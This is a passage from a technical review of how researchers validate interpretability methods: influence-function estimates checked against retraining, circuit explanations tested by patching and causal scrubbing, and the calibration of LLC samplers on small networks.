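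Published scores are not always comparable. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the version above, which correlates across subsets for each query. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print correlates across queries for each subset. A method could do well on the second version just by predicting which queries are hard for every model. Shuffling each query's scores among the training examples would expose this, because the shuffled scores would do almost as well.

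### Influence from sampled losses

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by asking how training data affect an average over many sampled models. Give each training example a weight βᵢ, and let the posterior density of a setting w be proportional to exp(−sum of βᵢℓᵢ(w)) times a prior, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The average of f under this posterior is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating the top one with respect to βᵢ contributes −E[f ℓᵢ], and differentiating the bottom one contributes E[f] E[ℓᵢ]. The result is the Bayesian influence function:

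∂E[f]/∂βᵢ = −(E[f ℓᵢ] − E[f] E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(f, ℓᵢ)

A sampler therefore only has to record losses. If the losses on the query and a training example tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, training on the example helps with the query.

In the four-point regression with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centered at w = 2 with variance 0.1. The covariance between the query loss and the loss on (2, 5) is 0.42. Of this, 0.40 comes from the slopes of the two losses and equals the ordinary influence estimate. The remaining 0.02 comes from their curvature. Kreer and colleagues show more generally that when a pull of strength γ keeps the samples near the trained model, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary influence function with γ added to every curvature. Other researchers already use this "damped" version because it makes the Hessian invertible.

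They tested the method on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, by retraining it on 100 random subsets and repeating the whole experiment five times. The Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC within the margin of error. They did slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods beat a plain comparison of gradients. The LDS itself varied substantially from one repetition to the next, while the methods largely agreed within each repetition. The researchers take this to mean either that the LDS is unreliable or that influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples. (The reference was also not quite the right one. The model that supplied the scores had trained for eight passes over the data, and the retrained models for one.)

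The Bayesian method did worse in the language-model test. After fine-tuning Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts, they obtained an LDS of 0.11 for the Bayesian method, 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for the plain gradient comparison. The 0.11 was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings, so it is probably optimistic. They attribute the poor result to the sampler, SGLD, which had the same difficulties on Pythia-1B. The strength of the pull, γ, may also matter. It was 62.5 times nβ in this run, so in any direction where the average loss had a curvature below 62.5, the target distribution depended more on the pull than on the data.

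For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, researchers inspected the influence estimates without retraining. The method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but they could also be found in a dictionary, and they do not show that deleting the French text from the training data would change the model's English.

### Agreement between estimators

Two estimators that make unrelated errors are unlikely to agree by chance. Kreer and colleagues use this argument when they compare their method with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, a larger image classifier. For a picture of a terrier, both methods ranked other terriers highest.

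The agreement is evidence against errors specific to one method, because EK-FAC's factorization and SGLD's sampling noise have little in common and are unlikely to produce the same ranking. But both methods estimate nearly the same quantity, so they would agree even if that quantity had nothing to do with retraining. Similarly, comparing chains with each other can't reveal a bias that they all share.

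The methods also disagreed in places, for instance about whether pictures of oranges help or hinder a model in recognizing a lemon. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both answers may be correct, at different levels of detail. That may be so, but the comparison doesn't test the methods if any result counts in their favor. Researchers who want to use it as a check should decide in advance how much disagreement would count as a failure.

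### An estimator trained on the check

Sun and colleagues trained their method, AirRep, on retraining outcomes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, separately on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, and recorded each resulting model's loss on other examples. They then trained a text encoder with 30 million parameters to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query. AirRep gives more weight to the examples in a subset that are most relevant to the query, instead of simply adding up individual scores. This allows for some interaction between examples.

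On four evaluation sets, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best version of LoGra, an influence method that compresses gradients to save computation. Most of the advantage came from two of the sets. AirRep scored 0.46 to LoGra's 0.27 on a set of safety data, but the two were nearly equal on the instruction dataset Tulu, at 0.151 and 0.149. The same encoder performed comparably to the best gradient methods on target models with up to seven billion parameters.

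AirRep learned from the kind of outcome that the LDS measures, so its lead over methods without that training is not surprising. The result is still a real prediction, because Sun and colleagues kept the evaluation data out of the encoder's training. The larger worry is that AirRep gives the same scores whichever model it is meant to explain. It can learn which texts generally help with which queries, but not why one model developed an unwanted behavior that another model with the same data did not. The best average rank correlation is also modest, at 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks.

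Kokhlikyan and colleagues obtained much lower scores on Llama 3.1 8B, where the LDS of three methods on a set of mathematics problems ranged from −0.003 to 0.009. They consider the LDS too noisy at this scale, so the low scores could be due to bad methods or a bad reference. Subsets that each contain 70% of the data overlap heavily and produce similar models, so the random seed accounts for a larger share of the differences between them.

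Their test of self-influence, which is how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that example, is more informative. LoGra's scores had almost no correlation with the retraining results. The variance of an example's loss across saved checkpoints, which requires no gradients, correlated well with them. The retraining results must therefore have contained a usable signal, so LoGra's low correlation counts as a failure of the method in that setting.

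### Recovering known sources

Researchers who plant the cause of a behaviour already know which examples an influence method should find, so they don't need to retrain the model to check the method's results. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* describes an experiment in which researchers changed 10% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The 10% of images with the largest self-influence included about 60% of the mislabelled ones.

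In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied tests of this kind to Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, they checked whether each of four methods ranked one of the 20 first among the training examples. Three of the methods use gradients (LiSSA and DataInf, which approximate the inverse Hessian, and one that omits it), and the fourth searches for training examples whose internal representations resemble the query's.

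| Harmful share of the data | Gradient-based methods, Llama2-7B | Similarity search, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

Choosing an example at random would succeed 8% of the time in the last row. Two of the gradient-based methods scored 0.3% or less, which suggests that they consistently selected certain harmless examples, perhaps those with unusually large gradients. On Mistral-7B, the gradient-based methods scored between 10% and 21% in the same condition, and the similarity search scored 96%.

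The answer key is credible for the harmful examples as a group. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on harmless data alone left the success rate of harmful requests below 1%, and the mixed data raised it to about 90%. Li and colleagues did not establish which of the 20 examples mattered most, so the test would miss errors in how a method ranks them. Their other tests depend on a weaker key. For sentences that express an emotion, for example, they assume that the most influential training examples express the same emotion. This assumption favors methods that search for similar examples, because it defines the right answer by similarity.

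Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same source dataset as the query, and their results show how misleading this test can be. On Tulu, an off-the-shelf text-similarity model and the smaller version of LoGra both scored 76.6%, but the similarity model had an LDS of 0.01, compared with 0.10 for LoGra. The source test did not reveal that the similarity model's predictions of retraining were nearly worthless.

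The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations for the failures is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping strength λ, and the influence function reduces to a comparison of gradients. Consistent with this, the methods they tested often gave nearly the same results with and without a Hessian. But in a direction with curvature μ, the damped inverse is 1/(μ + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if μ is much smaller than λ. Low rank doesn't guarantee that in the steep directions, where training gradients tend to lie. The explanation may therefore apply to the estimators they tested, at the damping they used, but not to EK-FAC, which they did not test.

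The second explanation is unstable convergence. The gradient-based methods remained erratic as fine-tuning went on, while the similarity search stayed accurate. This fits the early-stopping problem in the regression.

The third argument is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, although only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. This argument is weak because an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so the result depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

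### Changing the highest-ranked examples

Developers mostly want influence scores to help them change the training data, so the most practical check is to change the highest-ranked group and retrain. Li and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on only the examples each method selected. On two of three tasks, the similarity search produced better training sets than the influence methods. On the third, a set of arithmetic problems, training on any method's selection worked as well as training on the full data. Sun and colleagues selected 1,000 examples for each of 66 language tasks, and all but one of the methods they tried beat random selection.

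Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with between one and seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by estimated effect on 300 abstention queries, and selected the 2.5% predicted to help most and the 2.5% predicted to harm most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and rewrote its answers. Random groups served as controls, and every run used the same order of training examples to remove one source of random variation.

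Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. With other weights, the effect did not change steadily with the size of the change in weight. Rewriting the answers as refusals worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
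|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also refused more questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of justified abstentions fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

The rewriting results in the table do not show that influence functions predict accurately, because the formula concerns a small change in the weight of an unaltered example. Luo and colleagues say this explicitly and use the scores only as a guide to where to intervene. Doubling or deleting an example is much closer to the change the formula describes, and the scores did badly on both. They also did badly in the OLMo filtering experiments described at the start, where redundancy is one possible explanation.

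The rewriting results do support the claim that the ranking finds examples relevant to the behaviour. Both ends of the ranking contained unusually many unanswerable questions, and rewriting either end worked, so a simple search by topic might have done as well. Luo and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B by selecting examples with a probe, a linear readout of whether the model internally represents a question as unanswerable. The probe's choices were much less useful than EK-FAC's for strengthening abstention, possibly because many already contained refusals. Plain gradient comparisons also did worse than EK-FAC.

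A group test of this kind cannot show whether the examples within the group are ranked correctly. A team that runs one should include both a random group and a group chosen by text similarity. If the influence-ranked group does no better than the group chosen by text similarity, the gradients have added nothing beyond what text similarity provides.

### How large the retrained models were

The table lists the largest language model on which these studies compared each method with retraining of any kind.

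| Method | Largest model retrained | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence function | 14 million parameters | LDS | 0.11, half of EK-FAC's score |
| EK-FAC | 7 billion | Deleting or upweighting groups | Weak and inconsistent |
| LiSSA and DataInf | 7 billion | Training on selected examples | Worse than similarity search on two of three tasks |
| AirRep | 7 billion | LDS | Comparable to the best gradient methods |
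| LoGra | 8 billion | Self-influence from random subsets | Almost no correlation |
| Variance of loss across checkpoints | 8 billion | Self-influence from random subsets | High correlation |

Researchers have computed influence scores for much larger models. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite work that scaled EK-FAC to 52 billion parameters, but the evidence there is mainly that highly ranked texts look relevant. For the Bayesian influence function, the largest language model inspected is 200 times as large as the largest one with an LDS. The experiment on the nine-billion-parameter reward model narrows the gap for covariance methods in general, but it tested only a few chosen reweightings, not the scores of individual examples.

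All the language-model retraining in the table was fine-tuning, which takes a small fraction of the computation of the original training. If the painkiller answer came from a document in the original training data, none of these tests would show whether an influence method could find it.

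## Checking circuit explanations without testing every part

Checking an influence estimate usually requires training new models, but researchers can test a circuit on the trained model by overwriting some of its activations. A thorough test would have to overwrite too many combinations of parts, so in practice every circuit check leaves most of them out, which limits the claims it can support.

### Causal scrubbing on a very small network

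An example adapted from Chan and colleagues shows how causal scrubbing works. A network receives three numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 7, and must output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D outputs "yes" if either is. A fourth component, C, also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter.

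The hypothesis implies that some inputs are interchangeable. If A only checks whether the first number is above 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be as good as its activation on any other input that starts with a number above 3. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement of this kind, working backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
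2. D supposedly represents that answer, so pick another input with the same answer, such as (7, 0, 4).
3. A has to agree with (7, 0, 4) on the first check, which succeeds. Take its activation from a fresh input that also passes, such as (4, 2, 1).
4. B has to agree with (7, 0, 4) on the second check, which fails. Take its activation from another input that fails, such as (1, 3, 6).
5. Take C's activation from any input at all.
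6. Do the same one level down. For example, A supposedly ignores the second and third numbers, so feed it those numbers from an unrelated input.
7. Run D on the result and compare its answer with the right answer for the reference input.

If the hypothesis is true, the network still answers yes. Over many reference inputs, the score is

share recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (original loss − shuffled loss)

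The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's answers with labels at random. Suppose the loss is the error rate and the original network makes no errors. The right answer is yes three times in four, so shuffling gives an error rate of 37.5%. Under the true hypothesis, the error rate stays at zero, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. Under the false hypothesis that only A matters, the researcher can also randomize B. The network is then wrong a quarter of the time, so the hypothesis recovers one third.

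On the network that checks whether brackets balance, Chan and colleagues' full hypothesis recovered 72%, using activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. On the two-layer language model, a simple account of how it continues a repeated phrase recovered 35%, and several rounds of revisions raised this to 86%.

These scores mean little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. If every activation is important under a hypothesis, none can be replaced, so the hypothesis recovers 100% but explains nothing. Chan and colleagues moved from a version of the phrase hypothesis that recovered 91% to a more specific one that recovered 86%.

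### Errors that a high score can hide

A detailed hypothesis can also score well and be wrong. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an attention head raises the score of the right word by 10, a second head lowers it by 3, and the rest of the network raises it by 3. The total is 10, which is also what a hypothesis that includes only the first head predicts, so that hypothesis seems to explain everything although it omits the other two contributions. They think exact cancellation is unlikely by chance but could happen if researchers keep adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the score looks right.

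A hypothesis can even supply information that the network lacks. For example, suppose a network has to guess a random-looking bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. In hard rounds, which are equally common, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. A researcher falsely hypothesizes that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing treats a hard round as interchangeable with any easy round in which the network guessed that same answer, and swaps in such an easy round half the time. The average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points because the researcher used the correct answers to choose the replacements.

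The method also can't show which of two features a component detects if the two always occur together in the data. A detector of accented letters would pass as a detector of French words if every French word in the data had an accent.

Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation. They suggest letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the prediction changes. In the cancellation example, the adversary would add the second head, lowering the predicted total from 10 to 7. They had not worked out what to do when two hypotheses divide the network in incompatible ways.

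### Whether the bar is too high

The method has also drawn the opposite complaint. A commenter on the online version of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* worried that it "sets the bar too high" for calling something a circuit. A few months later, one of the researchers admitted to being confused about what the scores meant. They were inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but could not say whether 50% meant "mostly right" or "basically wrong". Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team and possibly the same researcher, later argued that explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks.

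The complaint is fair for modest claims. Someone who says only that certain heads matter to a behaviour doesn't need to recover 95% of the loss. But an account of how a model performs a task contains many claims, and errors in them can compound. Making all the permitted replacements together will detect some of these errors, though a low score doesn't show which claim is wrong.

The amount of computation required is a separate problem, as the number of routes through Pythia-1B suggests. Redwood Research confirmed that, in the worst case, this computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

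### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most circuit studies test the simpler claim that the listed components produce the model's behavior, whatever each one computes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues, defines three criteria for testing this claim. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

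F is the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one. M is the full model, C is the circuit run with every head outside it fixed at its average output, and K is a set of circuit components that the researcher removes from both M and C.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every possible K.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some K for which removing v as well as K makes a clear difference to F(C).

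The circuit is fairly faithful. F is 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit's F is within 0.46 of that, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

Completeness is needed because models contain backups. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit that includes only one route is perfectly faithful, but if the researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. Three heads normally copy the right name to the output, but when the researchers removed all three, the circuit's performance dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

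Testing every subset K is impractical because a circuit of 26 components has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. If each measurement of F took one second, testing every subset on both the circuit and the model would take more than four years. With 50 components, it would take about 70 million years.

The researchers therefore tried three ways of choosing K. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same function gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The third method, a greedy search, built K one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. It produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. A cruder circuit without the backup heads did worse on the random and group tests, but the greedy search found gaps of similar size in both circuits. Random sampling could therefore tell the worse circuit from the better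 one, but it wrongly suggested that the better one was complete.

The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, the researchers found a K for which the head's effect was at least 1% of the original score.

### Estimating every part's effect at once

In a large model, even testing parts one at a time can take too much computation. The direct test is activation patching, which overwrites one activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in the output. Each activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Patching them all would take about two-thirds as much computation as training Chinchilla. Testing every direct connection between neurons would take over a million times as many runs.

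Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient of the loss with respect to that activation

The researcher then actually patches the highest-ranked activations, which reveals any whose effect the formula overestimated. Underestimating an important activation is a more serious problem, because that activation never gets tested. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these underestimates.

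One is saturation. An attention weight, which determines how much a head takes from a given position, barely changes with its input when it is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and patching changes s from 10 to −10. The weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but extrapolating from the slope at s = 10 gives a fall of only 0.0009. The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps.

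The other cause is cancellation. If an activation has a direct effect of +1.00 on the output and an effect of −0.95 through later layers, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a cancellation in one estimate no longer hides the activation.

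In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with far fewer runs than the alternatives. AtP* improved on it, though its second correction helped less when results were averaged over many prompts.

AtP* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large an effect it could have missed. They overwrite random subsets of the components that AtP* ranked low. For each component, they compare the average effect of overwriting subsets that include it with the average for subsets that don't, so every run provides evidence about every component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a confidence level such as 99%.

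The bound relies on the effects of components roughly adding up, and it applies to each component separately. If two components back each other up, each has almost no effect on its own, so the bound could be small and correct even though the model can't do the task without at least one of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching gives less weight to a component when later ones compensate for its loss.

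### Finding components that back each other up

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, offer a cheaper way to find backups. They classify the connections into a component as three types of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Most methods start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time. It is also possible to start from a run on an altered prompt, such as one with a different name, and restore one connection at a time. With two inputs per gate, the results are:

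| Gate | Corrupting one input of a working gate | Restoring one input of a corrupted gate |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Output restored |
| ADDER | Half the output lost | Half the output restored |

Corrupting connections misses the inputs to OR gates, where backups are, and restoring connections misses the inputs to AND gates. Using both methods roughly doubles the number of runs, whereas testing every subset doubles it with each added component.

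Chen and colleagues added the second test to three existing search methods and applied them to GPT-2 small on three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. When run alone, the new circuits reproduced the behaviour about as well as those from the original methods. Removing the new circuits from the model did more damage than removing original circuits of the same size, which suggests that the new ones contained more of the backups. The new circuits also varied less between runs with different random seeds.

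To measure completeness, Chen and colleagues removed the whole circuit and checked whether the model could still do the task. This takes one intervention instead of 67 million, but it is a weaker test. Removing a single input disables an AND gate, so a circuit that includes only one input to each AND gate could still pass.

The combined method also misses some arrangements. Chen and colleagues mention XOR gates, which respond when exactly one input is active. Nested backups are another example. If a model succeeds when a and b both work, or when c and d both work, then neither corrupting nor restoring any single one of the four changes the result, so tests of single components would miss them all. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites redundant pathways as a reason strict necessity and sufficiency are so hard to show.

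### Edge pruning and benchmark scores

Edge pruning replaces the one-by-one search with training. It gives every connection an adjustable switch, then uses gradient descent to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

The training directly optimizes faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score on the same prompts is not independent evidence. The result also depends on the initial switch settings. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds. For 5,000-connection circuits on the names task, edge-pruning circuits from different seeds differed in about 510 more connections when the method used only corruption than when it also used restoration. For a gradient approximation similar to attribution patching, the increase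 was about 15. Edge pruning seems to include one of several interchangeable backups more or less at random, while the gradient method consistently leaves them all out. Similar circuits across runs are therefore not evidence that the circuits are complete.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, makes such methods easier to compare. Its circuit track covers models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that include the names task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It measures each method's faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, on a scale where 1 matches the full model, and summarizes the curve in two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform strongly. The second is the average distance from 1, which penalizes circuits for doing better than the model as well as worse. A method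 with a faithfulness of 1.3 over half the range and 0.7 over the other half would get 1.0 on the first score, the same as a method that matches the model at every size, and 0.3 on the second, where 0 is best.

On the benchmark, gradient approximations and trained switches did best. These results help a researcher choose a method, but they don't validate the circuit that the method finds in another model. The scores for the benchmark's language models measure faithfulness, so a circuit that omits backup components can also score well. The benchmark includes a network built with a known circuit, which allows a more direct comparison.

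### New inputs and random circuits

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how the model will behave on inputs they didn't use to find it. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small finds the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the other name should cause more errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, and the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The prediction could have failed, and it tested what the circuit computes as well as where it is. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

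Running the circuit alone on new kinds of sentence is a more routine check, but informative only if the circuit worked on the original kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit that a gradient method found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit that the same method found on three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85. At this size, the method hadn't found a working circuit for either kind of sentence, so the comparison can't show whether a working circuit would transfer.

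*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the search over subsets with statistical tests. In one such test, the researcher draws many random circuits the same size as the proposed one and counts how many do at least as well. If none of 999 random circuits does as well, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many subsets the circuit has.

Such a test is easy to pass, however. A random choice of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads includes all three of the main name-copying heads only about once in 190 draws, so a poor circuit that happened to contain those three could beat nearly all the random circuits. *MechRL* adds two stricter conditions to its comparison with random circuits. Removing the circuit from the full model must destroy the behaviour, and where researchers have already published a circuit for the task, the new one should contain its components,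 although this second check is only as reliable as the published circuit.

### The choice of replacement

The usual replacements for an activation (zero, an average, or its value on another prompt) test different claims. Suppose a component always outputs about 5, and later layers depend on that value. Setting it to zero breaks the model, so the component looks essential. Replacing it with the average or the value from another prompt changes nothing, which correctly shows that the component carries no information about the input. Chan and colleagues prefer values from other prompts for this reason, and because zeros and averages can put the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

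Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much this choice matters. They took published circuits and swapped some of their components to create many alternatives of equal size. They ranked the circuits by faithfulness, measured as closeness to the full model's output probabilities, and then checked how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. (One task, on comparing years, used correct answers instead of the model's own.)

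In the year-comparison task, using values from other prompts misranked 4.4% of pairs, while using zeros misranked 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. But zeros aren't always worst. In comparisons between the published names circuit and its alternatives, zeros misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while averages misranked 33.9%.

With values from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits in the year task were worse by an average of 1.2 percentage points, or about one prompt in a hundred, so some of these reversals may be noise. With zeros, the average gap was 25.5 points, which noise can't explain. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits from four automatic search methods, using values from other prompts, and found that between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs were misranked.

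They attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. To test this, they picked 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original model's signals, which reversed 96 of them. Because they selected both the cases and the signals, the 96% doesn't estimate how many misrankings have this cause. Their standard for which circuit is better also comes from an intervention, one that uses values from other prompts. The experiments therefore show that reasonable tests give different answers about which circuit is better, but they can't establish which circuit the unmodified model uses.

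### Different circuits that both pass

Two different circuits can pass the same test. The simplest case is the model with two identical routes, since each route is faithful on its own and neither needs a component of the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model's circuits as non-unique if two different circuits both preserve its accuracy to within a small tolerance, and calls the non-uniqueness "strong" if the two share few connections.

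The problem arises even in networks small enough to test exhaustively. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR perfectly. The researchers enumerated its possible circuits and found many that also computed XOR perfectly and, for each, several valid accounts of what its parts computed. More testing would therefore not always solve the problem. A completeness test can reveal that a circuit omits a backup, but it doesn't show what the components compute.

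Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the names circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the search objective, the replacement activations and the evaluation metric. The model has 32,491 connections at the level of detail he used. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met his threshold. He converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Early layers were identified in 47.9% of the circuits and late layers in 43.6%.

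The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, but this figure overstates their disagreement because the circuits differed so much in size. About a third had ten connections, and more than a third had at least 5,000. Even if a circuit of ten connections lies entirely inside one of 5,000, the two share only 0.2% of their combined connections.

A fairer comparison uses circuits of equal size and considers only which layers the statement names. The disagreement then falls to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches evidently found something real about the model, but two analysts with equally defensible settings would name different layers more than a quarter of the time. Mahale notes that the study covers only one model and one task.

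*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can also yield a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with guarantees of stability. Such guarantees make a circuit more reproducible, but a stable method could still miss part of the mechanism, for example by always returning the same one of two backup routes.

### Which claims survive each check

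The table applies to a circuit that has passed the check in the left-hand column.

| Check | A given part matters | The listed parts suffice | Nothing else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting one part changes the output | Yes, for the replacement used | No | No |
| AtP* with its bound on missed parts | Yes, once patching confirms it | No | Only that no missed part has a large effect alone |
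| The circuit works when run alone | No, it may include idle parts | Yes, for those prompts and replacements | No |
| Removing the whole circuit destroys the behaviour | Only that something in it does | No | Only that no backup can do the whole task |
| Corrupting and restoring single connections | Yes | Only with a separate faithfulness test | Rules out simple backups, not nested ones |
| The circuit beats random ones of equal size | No | Only that its size doesn't explain its score | No |
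| Causal scrubbing recovers nearly all the performance | Not each part separately | Yes, on that data | No, because omitted effects can cancel |

It is easiest to defend the claim that a part matters, because a single well-chosen intervention can establish it. The claim that the listed parts are sufficient needs more qualification, since different replacement values or prompts may reverse the result. A researcher usually cannot establish that nothing else contributes, and can only put a bound on the effects that a particular search would have found.

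In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads of the names circuit reproduce 87% of the model's performance on these sentences when the other heads are held at their averages. However, the circuit failed the completeness check. Testing all 67 million subsets would have taken too much compute, but the greedy search was feasible and found gaps almost as large as the model's whole score. A report on the circuit has to include this failure and cannot call the circuit complete.

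## Calibrating a substitute check where the right answer is known

Researchers often justify a substitute check with an argument for why it should work. They can also calibrate it against answers from another source, either by running it alongside the formal check on models small enough for both or by running it on a system built to have a known answer. These test models are much smaller or more artificial than the models researchers want to measure, so the calibration is useful only if it carries over to those models.

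### SGLD beside a sampler with the full test

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with MALA, which tests every move on the full data. Their ReLU network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, giving 800 weights, not counting any biases. They set the weights at random, used the network to label the training data without noise, and estimated the LLC at those weights with both samplers. They repeated this for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

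The estimates agreed almost exactly at every dataset size, and SGLD took far less computation. Across these sizes nβ rose from about 22 to about 8,700, so the estimates agreed for both broad and narrow targets. This is good evidence that batch gradients and the missing test did little harm in this network.

The comparison is no evidence about larger networks, because it used only one model size. The labels also had no noise, so batches hardly differed near the true parameter setting. Both samplers used the same step size, 10⁻⁵. If that was small enough for MALA to accept nearly every move, its accept/reject step had almost nothing to correct, and the comparison mostly measured the effect of using batches.

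Agreement with MALA doesn't show that an estimate is accurate either, because nobody knows the true LLC of this network and two chains that start in the same place could miss the same region. Furman and Lau say that accuracy in nonlinear networks can't be established until mathematicians derive their true LLCs.

The comparison could be extended to larger networks. danmackinlay's *lambda_hat* provides code for checking LLC samplers against HMC on networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. HMC is expected to become impractical beyond that size.

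### A network whose LLC can be worked out by hand

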